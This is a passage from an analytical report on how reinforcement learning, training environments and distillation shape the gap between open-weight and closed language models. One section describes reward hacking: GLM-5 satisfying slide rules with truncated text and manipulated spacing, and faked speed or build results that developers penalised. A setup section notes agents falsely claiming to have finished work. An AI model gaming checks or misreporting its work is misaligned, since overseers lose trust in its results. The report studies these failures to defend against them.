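
A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

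Rare outcomes get more weight. If only one of the eight attempts is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are right, the one failure gets −2.65.

The software limits how much one batch can change the model. In Z.ai's version, a good attempt can't raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 28%, and a bad attempt can't lower it further once it has fallen by 20%. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, because the program checks only the result. Training on a correct solution that contains a pointless detour therefore makes the detour more probable too. This tends to average out over many problems, since useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

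### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. No attempt scores above the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all eight succeed.

If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% success rate, that is about 8% for 8 attempts and about 28% for 32, the number Z.ai used in GLM-5's reasoning training. A better model helps more than extra attempts. With a 10% success rate, the chance is 57% for 8 attempts and 97% for 32.

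A stronger starting model therefore learns from more of the same tasks. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 hard problems and their models make 8 attempts at each. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will solve about 570 of the problems at least once, while a model that succeeds on 1% will solve about 77. On easy problems the advantage reverses, because the stronger model solves them every time and learns nothing more from them. Developers therefore match tasks to the model. Z.ai kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never but that a stronger closed model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Requiring that the stronger model could solve them also removes many problems that are impossible or have a wrong reference answer.

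Success is rarer on longer tasks. If a task has 200 steps that must all go right, a model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time finishes the task 13% of the time, while a model that does so 98% of the time finishes it less than 2% of the time. In groups of 8 attempts, the first model succeeds at least once on about 68% of such tasks and the second on about 13%. On a 10-step task, both would almost always succeed at least once. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but a small difference in accuracy per step still becomes a large difference in success over a long task.

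Long attempts also take more computation to generate, and each still ends in a single reward spread over thousands of tokens. The simulated computer in which the agent works can also crash for reasons unrelated to the model, which makes the attempt look like a failure. Z.ai discards these attempts. If more than half of the group remains, it fills the gaps with copies of the valid attempts. Otherwise, it drops the group.

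According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's account of Moonshot's report, most open-weight developers have stayed at about a trillion parameters and concentrated on post-training. Moonshot expects their models to converge with one another while the gap to the strongest closed models widens. The arithmetic above gives one reason why better post-training might not make up for a weaker starting model. But Moonshot had an interest in making this argument, because it was also explaining its decision to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

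### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI reported large gains from this kind of training in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. OpenAI said that scores kept rising as it did more reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the algorithm, the tasks or the rewards.

DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, together with the weights of R1. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, it applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. The program rewarded only correct answers and a required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its answers grew longer although the program did not reward length.

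R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added training stages for R1. It trained the pretrained model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used the resulting model to generate most of a new set of about 800,000 training examples, keeping only correct reasoning, then went back to the pretrained model and trained it on that set. A last round of reinforcement learning added scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek also used R1 to teach smaller models.

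The gains were very uneven. DeepSeek reported these scores for R1, for V3 (the assistant it had built earlier from the same pretrained model) and for o1:

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |

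R1's odds of solving an AIME problem were about six times V3's, but its odds on SWE-bench Verified were only 1.3 times V3's. DeepSeek explained that it had not used much reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking them takes a long time, which slows the whole training loop. Checking the answer to a competition problem takes a fraction of a second. In this case the gains depended on how long the check took, as well as on whether a program could do it.

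### What developers reported in 2026

Since then, the training method has changed less than the scale and variety of the tasks. For V4, DeepSeek kept GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It trained specialist models on problems and rewards from their own domains, such as mathematics and programming, and merged more than ten of them into one. To merge them, it had the combined model write its own attempts and trained it to bring its predicted probabilities at every token closer to those of the relevant specialist. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, and here the teachers are DeepSeek's own models.

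Moonshot did something similar for K3. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article based on Moonshot's report, describes nine models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot set a token budget for every problem and gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded it. It started with a large budget, shrank it to get the models that reason more briefly, and then merged all nine by on-policy distillation. In the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot credits this training for the model's ability to combine skills and work reliably on long tasks.

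Developers disagree about whether specialist models are necessary. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools together, in roughly equal parts, and reports steady gains in each. DeepSeek says mixed training and merging weights directly often degrade performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models whose training data and code are also public, was nonetheless built by merging the weights of specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then repairing the result with further training on examples. DeepSeek later merged weights between successive training runs.

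In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it introduced no new post-training algorithm for this smaller model from September. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the tasks. The model's scores on coding benchmarks kept rising as DeepSeek ran more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the pretraining data, so the final scores alone cannot confirm how much the tasks contributed. But the claim fits the other developers' accounts. If they all use much the same algorithm, differences between domains should come mainly from the tasks and checks available in each one, and from the abilities the model already has.

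### Do checkable domains catch up first?

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, expected a steady gap of about six months overall in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). Coding was the one domain where he expected open models to stay close behind, because of the public code on GitHub and the gains still available from verifiable rewards.

Mathematics fits the prediction, at least at the level of school competitions. CAISI's mathematics tests came from 2024 and 2025, so contamination could have helped the newest models. The 2026 AIME avoids this problem for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two open-weight models released before the exam took place in February. Z.ai measured 92.7% for V3.2 and 92.5% for K2.5, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 93.3% for Opus 4.5. Like the older exams, the 2026 AIME has few questions, and top models score near the maximum.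 IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, is harder and leaves more room to tell models apart. GPT-5.2 scored 86.3% on it, the open-weight GLM-5 82.5% and Opus 4.5 78.5%.

Moonshot published the most recent broad comparison across coding and other domains on its product site when it announced K3. The table below uses scores from Kimi (2026) to compare K3 with the best closed model on each test. The last column gives the closed model's odds divided by K3's. For GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work in pairs, the column gives the closed model's odds of winning a comparison.

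| Benchmark | Tasks | K3 | Best closed model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | long software projects | 42.0 | 40.0 (Opus 4.8) | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 88.3 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science, multiple choice | 93.5 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.1 |
| DeepSWE | software engineering | 67.5 | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions | 56.0 | 63.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 1.3 |
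| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 (Claude Fable 5) | 1.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | office work, rating | 1668 | 1760 (Claude Fable 5) | 1.7 |

Most of the coding results support Lambert. K3 matches the best closed model on Terminal-Bench, is slightly ahead on SWE Marathon and is not far behind on DeepSWE. The widest gap is in office work, such as reports and presentations, where no program can decide whether the result is good. But these figures come from K3's developer, Moonshot, which ran models inside different agent programs, and that affects scores. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were far behind on CAISI's private test of porting programs, which is also scored by running tests. There is no comparable CAISI result for K3, so it is unclear how close it would come to the best closed models on an unfamiliar coding test.

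Humanity's Last Exam contradicts the simple version of the prediction. Its very difficult questions were written by academic experts, and nearly all have a definite answer that a grader can compare with a reference, yet K3 still trails by 10 points. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the model already gives occasionally. If the model never learned an obscure fact in pretraining, all its attempts fail and the training gives no signal, however exact the check. Tools narrow the gap slightly, as expected if some of the missing knowledge can be looked up. DeepSeek describes the same pattern in V4.1-Flash, which it considers level with leading closed models on standard agentic benchmarks but behind on science-oriented agentic tasks that require expert knowledge.

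ARC-AGI-2 and cyber are also exceptions to the prediction that open-weight models do better than average in exactly checkable domains, but for different reasons from the earlier ones. ARC-AGI-2 has exact answers, yet V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on it by a wide margin, with a lag close to the overall estimates. Its puzzles are designed so that practice on one helps little with the next, and an exact check is of limited use to a developer without suitable practice tasks. In cyber, many tasks have an unambiguous test of success, but Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 7 months.

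### Long tasks

In February, long tasks looked like another exception. Z.ai compared GLM-5 with Opus 4.5 on its own coding benchmark and on public ones. Opus 4.5 led by 3 points on the short repairs of SWE-bench Verified (80.9% against 77.8%) and by 9 points on chains of dependent changes to one project (61.6% against 52.3%). Its odds of success were 1.2 times GLM-5's on the short repairs and 1.5 times on the chains.

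Z.ai's test of building websites shows this more directly. Each project has a checklist of features. The figures below give the share of checklist items that work and the share of projects in which every item works, for three common ways to build a web page.

| Type of project | GLM-5, items | Opus 4.5, items | GLM-5, whole projects | Opus 4.5, whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 76.3% | 82.2% | 38.9% | 52.2% |
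| React | 71.0% | 70.7% | 34.6% | 39.7% |
| Vue | 77.1% | 74.3% | 32.7% | 46.9% |

In Vue, GLM-5 got more features right than Opus 4.5, but its project completion rate was 14 points lower. Its mistakes must have been spread across more projects, so that one or two mistakes made many of them fail. A model like this would rarely receive a reward for completing an entire project, and the more frequent rewards for each feature would do little to teach it to finish.

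By July the pattern had at least one exception. In Moonshot's table, GLM-5.2 scored 13% on SWE Marathon and K3, released about a month later, scored 42%, ahead of every closed model listed. On Terminal-Bench, which has shorter tasks, the two open-weight models were less than 6 points apart. This is consistent with the 200-step example, in which small gains in reliability per step produce large gains over a long task. Once a model succeeds occasionally, reinforcement learning also has successes to reward. This is one possible explanation, based on two models and one benchmark, and K3 is also much larger. Moonshot does say that it put particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. It warns that, as a side effect, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

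If this reading is right, rare success on long tasks delays open-weight models but doesn't prevent them from catching up. The gap would persist until a developer's model can complete some of the tasks, and then shrink quickly.

### Tasks without an exact check

No program can decide whether a medical answer is helpful or an essay is well argued. Developers used to handle such tasks by asking people which of two answers they preferred and training a separate model to predict their choices. A newer approach uses rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for each task. A rubric for a question about chest pain, for example, might require the answer to tell the patient when to call an ambulance. A model judges which criteria an answer meets, software adds up the points, and training proceeds as before with the total as the reward.

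*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach by training a small open-weight model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. It compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which the judge gave each answer a single overall mark. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the simpler reward on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics, so part of that gain may come from training on the same form of grading. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, is better evidence that the model's knowledge or reasoning improved.

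Open-weight developers have adopted the idea. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with rubrics the model uses to judge its own answers. DeepSeek did the same for V4 and trained the model to judge and to answer at the same time. It says this let it use only a small number of human annotations. For general conversation, Z.ai combines rewards from fixed rules, models trained to output a score, and language models that write an evaluation. It finds that rules are precise but narrow, that score models are consistent but easier for the model in training to exploit, and that written evaluations are harder to exploit but vary more between runs.

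A judge's random errors matter most where success is rare. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 6% of failed attempts, and the model really solves the task 1% of the time. A group of 8 attempts will contain a true success about 8% of the time but a false pass about 39% of the time. A rare pass has a large effect on training because its reward is far above the group's average, so most of the training on that task would reinforce mistakes that fooled the judge. An error rate of 6% is not unusually high. When Z.ai had an AI agent test the features of generated websites, the agent agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 items, and they disagreed mainly about visual quality.

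A sound exact check does not have this problem. Rubrics therefore work best where the model already succeeds fairly often, and probably help less on the hard, open-ended work where closed models lead. This would fit K3's result in office work, but closed developers face the same difficulty and may have better judges or more human feedback.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The model doesn't have to intend this. If an attempt happens to exploit a loophole and scores well, training makes that behaviour more probable.

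Z.ai could not score beauty directly when it trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, so it wrote rules about fonts, colours, spacing and the size of each element on the rendered page. The model found ways to meet the rules with bad slides, such as cutting off text that was too long for the page or manipulating the spacing. Z.ai then changed the software that renders the slides to close these loopholes.

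The final results show that it is much easier to improve what a rule measures. The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. When people compared slides from GLM-5 and the older GLM-4.5, they preferred GLM-5's overall 67.5% of the time, but preferred its layout only 57.5% of the time. GLM-5 was also better in other ways, so these preferences do not measure the effect of the rewards alone.

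Reward hacking also occurs with exact checks, because a test suite covers only the behaviour its authors thought of. When Moonshot trained K3 to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, it compared their correctness and speed with those of versions written by human experts. It also penalised several shortcuts that make a program look faster, such as storing results for inputs it has already processed or calculating with less precision. Web projects received no reward if they failed to build or the model had faked the result. Moonshot scored agents' work on a disposable copy of their environment so that scoring would not disturb the original.

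When DeepSeek builds coding tasks for V4.1-Flash, separate agents remove traces of the solution from the environment. After other agents have attempted a task, another agent reads the attempts and looks for ways the task can be cheated. Tasks that fail this inspection go back for repair. Every task and every new loophole requires more of this work, so a trustworthy check can take a lot of effort to build even when it takes almost no compute to run.

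## Synthetic tasks and training environments

A check is useful for training only if the developer has enough tasks to apply it to. Reinforcement learning uses tasks up as the model masters them, and people write new ones slowly. Developers therefore use models and programs to produce tasks in bulk. Each task needs a setting for the model to act in and a way to score the result, and researchers call the three together a training environment. Environments are much easier to produce for some domains than for others, which might explain why open-weight models catch up faster in some domains.

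### Breaking working software

Software is easy to supply because GitHub, the main site for sharing code, holds a vast number of public projects, and many of them include tests. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, introduced a pipeline that turns popular Python projects into repair tasks:

1. An agent installs a project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation, which takes about 7 minutes, and confirms that more than 80% of the tests pass.
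2. A program or a language model inserts a fault. The program might delete a loop or change an operator. The model might rewrite a function from its description, or undo an improvement that the project's developers once made.
3. The software runs the tests again and keeps the fault only if a test that used to pass now fails. About half of the faults qualify.
4. A language model writes a bug report from the fault, the failing test and the error messages.

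The resulting tasks have the same form as those in SWE-bench Verified, and the original code guarantees that a solution exists.

Producing 50,137 tasks from 128 projects took about 20 hours of one researcher's time and cost $1,360, or less than 3 cents a task, though that total covered bug reports for only 10,000 of them. A small model trained on faults that a simple program had inserted at random scored 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 9.2% for one trained on undone real changes, a difference well within the margin of error. A model trained on bugs that a language model had been directly asked to write scored lower, at 5.7%.

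For their main result, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, attempt thousands of the tasks. They then trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 5,016 of the successful attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 7% to 40%.

Other researchers build tasks from real bugs in a project's history. They start with the code before a developer's change and keep the change as a task if it makes a failing test pass without breaking any others. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports that 102,582 candidate changes from 3,971 projects yielded only 2,308 tasks, or about 2%.

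Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, obtained far more tasks by having agents supply what a project lacks. One agent installs the software, another writes tests for the change, and a third writes a problem description that does not give away the solution. Starting from 6 million changes, the researchers produced 100,000 tasks from 5,200 projects. Four doctoral students checked a sample of 100 and judged 94 valid.

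The newest pipelines use real fixes to learn how faults arise. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real fixes and used a single graphics card to train a 9-billion-parameter model to break working code in similar ways. Engineers who compared faults from the better version of the system with real ones judged the synthetic fault more likely to occur in practice 61% of the time. Four small models solved 17% to 37% of the synthetic tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the difficulty may come from the bug reports, which a model also writes and which may omit something the tests require.

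### Simulating tools and users

An agent that books flights or updates a customer database needs software to act on. Real services are expensive to connect, hold private data and often restrict access, so Moonshot simulated them. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had a model invent over 20,000 more, starting from broad categories such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents by combining different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each agent with a rubric that defines success.

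Separate models also simulate the user and the tools. The simulated user has a personality and writing style. The tool simulator keeps track of what earlier calls changed, so that a cancelled order stays cancelled, and it sometimes returns an error or a partial result. A judge model compares each finished conversation with the rubric, and Moonshot trained K2 only on the ones that passed.

K2 scored 66.1% on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations, and Claude Opus 4 scored 67.6%. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, where K2 scored 65.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5%. These results don't isolate the effect of simulation well, because Tau²-Bench resembles K2's training data in using simulated users and tools, and K2 also had a good deal of other training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company Upstage, isolates the effect better. That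 model reached 60 points on Tau²-Bench after training on simulated conversations alone, without any reinforcement learning dedicated to tool use.

When a model simulates a tool, the simulation is only as accurate as the model's knowledge of the real tool. Moonshot acknowledges this limit and runs real code for programming tasks, in a system that supports more than 10,000 isolated machines at once.

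### Turning desktop programs into environments

Computer-use agents operate programs as people do, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Setting up a realistic program for them can take an expert weeks, because the program has to contain plausible data. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used agents to do this setup.

The researchers started from a list of about 16,600 programs that American workers use, weighted by the economic output of the occupations that use them. Only about 3,400 could run in an isolated environment. The others required a paid licence, an online account or special hardware, or had no graphical interface. They chose 200 programs, replacing important ones that did not qualify with similar programs.

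For each program, an agent writes the installation scripts, downloads real data such as public medical scans, and takes screenshots as evidence that the program works. The agent often claims to have finished when the program is stuck on a setup screen or contains placeholder data, so a separate agent audits the evidence and sends back a list of problems. An agent then carefully writes and tests 5 tasks for the program, and a cheaper model uses these as examples to write 75 more. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained.

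A model scores each attempt against a checklist. It is also given information from the setup scripts that is hidden from the agent, such as the location of a tumour in a scan. On 60 attempts, its verdicts agreed with human judges 93% of the time. Model-written scoring programs agreed only 43% of the time, mostly because they could not read the files the agents produced. Writing a reliable scoring program for every task would bring back the cost that the pipeline removes.

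### Which domains are easy to supply

These pipelines depend on public raw material, an environment that is inexpensive to run, and an automatic check, which together keep the cost of each task low.

| Domain | Raw material | Setting | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | public code | the project itself | the project's tests |
| Tool use | public and invented tool descriptions | models playing tools and users | a model with a rubric |
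| Desktop programs | free programs, public data | the real program, if it can run in isolation | a model with a checklist and hidden answers |
| Law, health records, company systems | mostly confidential files | copies that someone must build | mostly expert judgement |

The source material for training environments also determines which skills developers can train. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) notes that software environments come largely from existing GitHub projects, which makes it hard to assemble balanced training data for the full range of programming skills. Most large public datasets consist of bug fixes and small changes to Python projects.

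In professional domains such as law and medicine, developers cannot download real client files or patient records, so they have to pay experts to invent realistic ones and then build software for agents to use them in. Dataconomy reports that Mercor, a supplier of training data, is developing simulated software in which agents practise reviewing patient records and legal contracts. Even copying public websites takes a lot of routine engineering, which is why, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, AI developers outsource much of it.

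Closed developers also learn from their paying customers, who run agents on their own code, contracts and accounts and complain when the agents fail. These complaints show the developer which practice tasks to build, even if it never trains on the customers' files. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer usually learns nothing about how it performed. Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to their models, so they receive some feedback. It is unclear how much customer feedback helps. In February, Lambert listed user data among the closed developers' advantages, along with compute and data purchases, but thought all of them were producing "relatively fine margins".

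### What developers pay

In April, Lambert (2026) suggested in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the advantage might grow in specialised fields such as accounting, law and health care. Lambert argues that the tasks that matter change every 12 to 18 months, and that the focus is now moving from coding to these fields, where data are more private. The leading American developers pay "astronomical sums" for new environments and data sets, and the developers following them, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount.

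On this account, open-weight models keep up as long as someone can build an environment that mirrors a public benchmark. Lambert expects them to struggle in the newer domains, but acknowledges that very little evidence exists yet on how models compare there.

Public figures on spending vary widely, and none comes from a buyer. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, a venture capital firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic may not spend as much as it discussed, and Wing's estimate leaves out other domains and in-house work.

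Developers have a reason to pay far more than the 3 cents a SWE-smith task costs, because a flawed task wastes the compute spent on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a typical attempt at a leading-edge training task uses about 100,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4, each attempt costs $1.50, so several hundred attempts at one task cost several hundred dollars. Mechanize expected the cost per task to reach a few thousand dollars within a year. It sells environments, so it benefits from the argument, but the arithmetic is sound for any developer that makes hundreds of attempts at each task.

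Chinese developers may not wait for discounted environments. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes by someone who follows the industry, reports that Chinese developers consider purchased environments poor and usually build their own. ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house annotation teams. The notes are second-hand, but DeepSeek and Moonshot also describe extensive pipelines of their own. If most Chinese developers work this way, the price of environments matters less to them than the supply of raw material, which is plentiful for code and scarce for law.

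### Does a larger supply close the gap?

At first sight, the history of public software tasks suggests that it does. SWE-Gym, an academic data set from December 2024, contained 2,400 real tasks from 11 projects, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained a model of similar size on solutions to a quarter of their 100,000 tasks, and it scored 64.0%.

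However, they also applied the new training procedure to the old SWE-Gym tasks, using a newer starting model and worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and the resulting model scored 54.8%. So about 34 of the 43 points came from better models and methods, and only about 9 from better tasks. Training on the 50,000 SWE-smith tasks gave 54.6%, no better than training on SWE-Gym's 2,400.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that real tasks are more effective than synthetic ones. Their comparison only partly supports this, since SWE-Gym's tasks are real too. The new set may do better because it draws on 5,200 different projects, or because its tasks are longer and harder.

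Closed developers can also train on public tasks, so a public supply does not favour open-weight developers. When K2 came out in July 2025, Claude Opus 4's odds of solving a SWE-bench Verified problem were 1.4 times K2's. In December 2025, the odds ratio between GPT-5.2 (80.0%) and the open-weight MiniMax-M2.1 (74.0%) was also 1.4. By spring 2026, the odds for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview were about three times those for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These scores come from different evaluators, but they do not show the gap narrowing as the public supply grew.

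The public tasks help weaker models catch up with stronger ones. Zhao and colleagues' small model started at 22% and finished 9 points behind DeepSeek-V3.2, the much larger model that wrote the worked solutions it trained on. For a developer that already has a strong model and its own task pipeline, another public data set probably adds much less.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Within software repair, the gains carry over to new projects. SWE-smith and Zhao and colleagues' data set both leave out the projects in SWE-bench Verified, yet models trained on them improved on that benchmark. Drawing examples from more projects also helps. Yang and colleagues always used 700 worked examples but drew them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, and scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. Extra training on SymPy, a mathematics library, raised a model's score on SymPy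 tasks from 33.3% to 42.4% and slightly lowered its score on other tasks. There were only 22 SymPy tasks, so the gain amounts to about two more solved.

Harder tasks of a similar kind give a less favourable picture. Chen and colleagues tested small models on SWE-bench Verified and on DeepSWE, whose tasks human experts designed:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.8% | 54.4% |
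| GLM-5.3 Flash | 94.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.6% | 24.3% |

The three Chinese models easily beat OpenAI's small model on both benchmarks, but their advantage in odds is smaller on DeepSWE. The odds ratio falls from 4.9 to 3.7 for DeepSeek's model, from 6.8 to 5.4 for Z.ai's and from 14 to 4.4 for Alibaba's. This pattern would fit if part of their skill were specific to the older benchmark, through contamination or practice on similar tasks. But the ratios are imprecise for scores near 97%, and the comparison includes only one closed model.

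PortBench is even further from the public training tasks. The median task in Zhao and colleagues' set changes three files and adds 43 lines in a single language, while PortBench requires writing a whole program in a different language. V4 Pro's weak result on PortBench is consistent with the idea that practice on small repairs does not transfer well to long tasks that involve building a program. But DeepSeek does not publish its full set of training tasks, so V4 Pro may have trained on larger ones.

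Gym-Anything provides the most direct test of transfer because it controlled which programs a model trained on. It trained a model with 2 billion parameters on about 2,000 of Kimi K2.5's successful attempts at the training tasks. Training on all 200 programs raised the smaller model's average checklist score on the test tasks from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100. Gym-Anything also trained other copies on a quarter or half of the programs and tested each copy on programs it had and had not seen.

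Training on 50 programs raised the score on those programs from 16.7 to 24.2, but on the other 150 only from 12.3 to 14.1. Across the two experiments, a model got 65–87% of the gain from training on all 200 programs when tested on programs it had trained on, and 22–27% when tested on new ones. Aggarwal and colleagues note that larger models may generalise better, and results from a model this small probably understate how much K3 or V4 Pro could transfer.

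If transfer is this limited, developers need separate training environments for each kind of software and each profession. Whoever pays for an environment first then leads in that domain until others can buy or build something similar. This would also help explain why open-weight models lag further on private benchmarks, which nobody can copy into an environment.

The same experiments also suggest one reason large differences in spending might produce modest gaps. Each doubling of the training data, through either more programs or more tasks, raised the average score by about 3.5 points. At that rate, a developer with ten times as many tasks as its rival would be only about 12 points ahead. Such diminishing returns would fit Lambert's "fine margins", although larger models might follow a different curve.

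Office work fits the supply explanation, since there is little public raw material for it and it was where K3 had its widest gap in Moonshot's comparison. But office work also lacks an exact check, so the result cannot show whether limited supply or the lack of an exact check matters more. Desktop programs may eventually offer a better test. On the Gym-Anything test tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% and Kimi K2.5 passed 12.8%, and both models came out before the training tasks were public. If limited supply holds open-weight models back, later ones should narrow that gap faster than the gap on commercial programs that nobody can run in isolation.

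## Training on the outputs of closed models

A developer that lacks practice tasks or a reliable way to check answers in some domain can send many questions to a model that already does well there, the teacher, and train its own model, the student, on the replies. This is called distillation. Closed developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when an open-weight developer trains on a closed competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms of service. If some abilities pass from teacher to student more easily than others, distillation from closed models could make open-weight models catch up faster in some domains than in others.

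### Forms of distillation

The simplest method trains the student model to reproduce the teacher's final answers, without the reasoning behind them. For an agent, the equivalent training data is a record of its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed.

The student can learn much more from the teacher's reasoning, including how to break a problem into steps, check an intermediate result and abandon a wrong approach.

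A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Ordinary text would show the student only the word Canberra. With the probabilities, the training software can measure how far the student is from the teacher:

D = Σ q(w) ln(q(w) / p(w)),

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the student gives the three cities 50%, 45% and 5%, D is about 0.37. Training pushes D towards zero, where the two models agree. The student gets this detailed correction at every token.

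In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and Moonshot use to merge their own specialist models, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it, so the corrections apply to the student's own mistakes. A student that trains only on the teacher's text sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher would not make.

In reinforcement learning, the teacher can score the student's attempts against a rubric, which is most useful for work that no program can check. The teacher can also write the practice tasks.

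Closed developers limit some of these methods by controlling what customers see. Providers of the leading models already hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with a summary (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *The Distillation Game*).

| Method | Possible through a paid interface that hides reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Final answers and actions | yes |
| Full reasoning | no, only from summaries or reconstructions |
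| Token probabilities | not in full, since the method needs the teacher's whole distribution for text the student wrote |
| Teacher as grader or task writer | yes |

A developer can ask the teacher model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. This explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but that may not matter much for training as long as the steps are sound.

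### Learning from an agent's actions

Hiding the reasoning protects an agent less than it protects a model that answers mathematics questions. A customer's own software usually has to carry out the agent's commands, so the developer cannot hide them.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tested how much a student can learn from these actions alone. Their teacher was an open-weight DeepSeek model with visible reasoning, so they could compare these students with ones that also saw the reasoning. They collected 15,885 successful attempts at customer-service tasks for an online shop and 1,986 at planning trips.

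In the main method, the student attempts each task with a hint taken from a successful attempt by the teacher. The hint can be the full list of tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a summary the student has written. Training rewards the student for succeeding with the hint and, at the same time, teaches the same model to behave that way without it. A penalty keeps the model's behaviour with and without the hint similar, because a student that relies heavily on hints would learn habits it cannot reproduce without them.

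The hints help with tasks on which every attempt would otherwise fail and so give no training signal.

Student models trained this way beat students that first learned from the teacher's full reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. They also improved on airline customer service and seven sets of search questions that were not in their training. The students were small, with about 8 billion parameters in the main results, and the trip-planning task had only 45 training problems. But the experiment shows that hidden reasoning is not a major obstacle to distilling tool use.

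### What transfers in each domain

Early results were discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) evaluated small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models as competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that they had copied its style but closed little of the gap in knowledge and problem-solving, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

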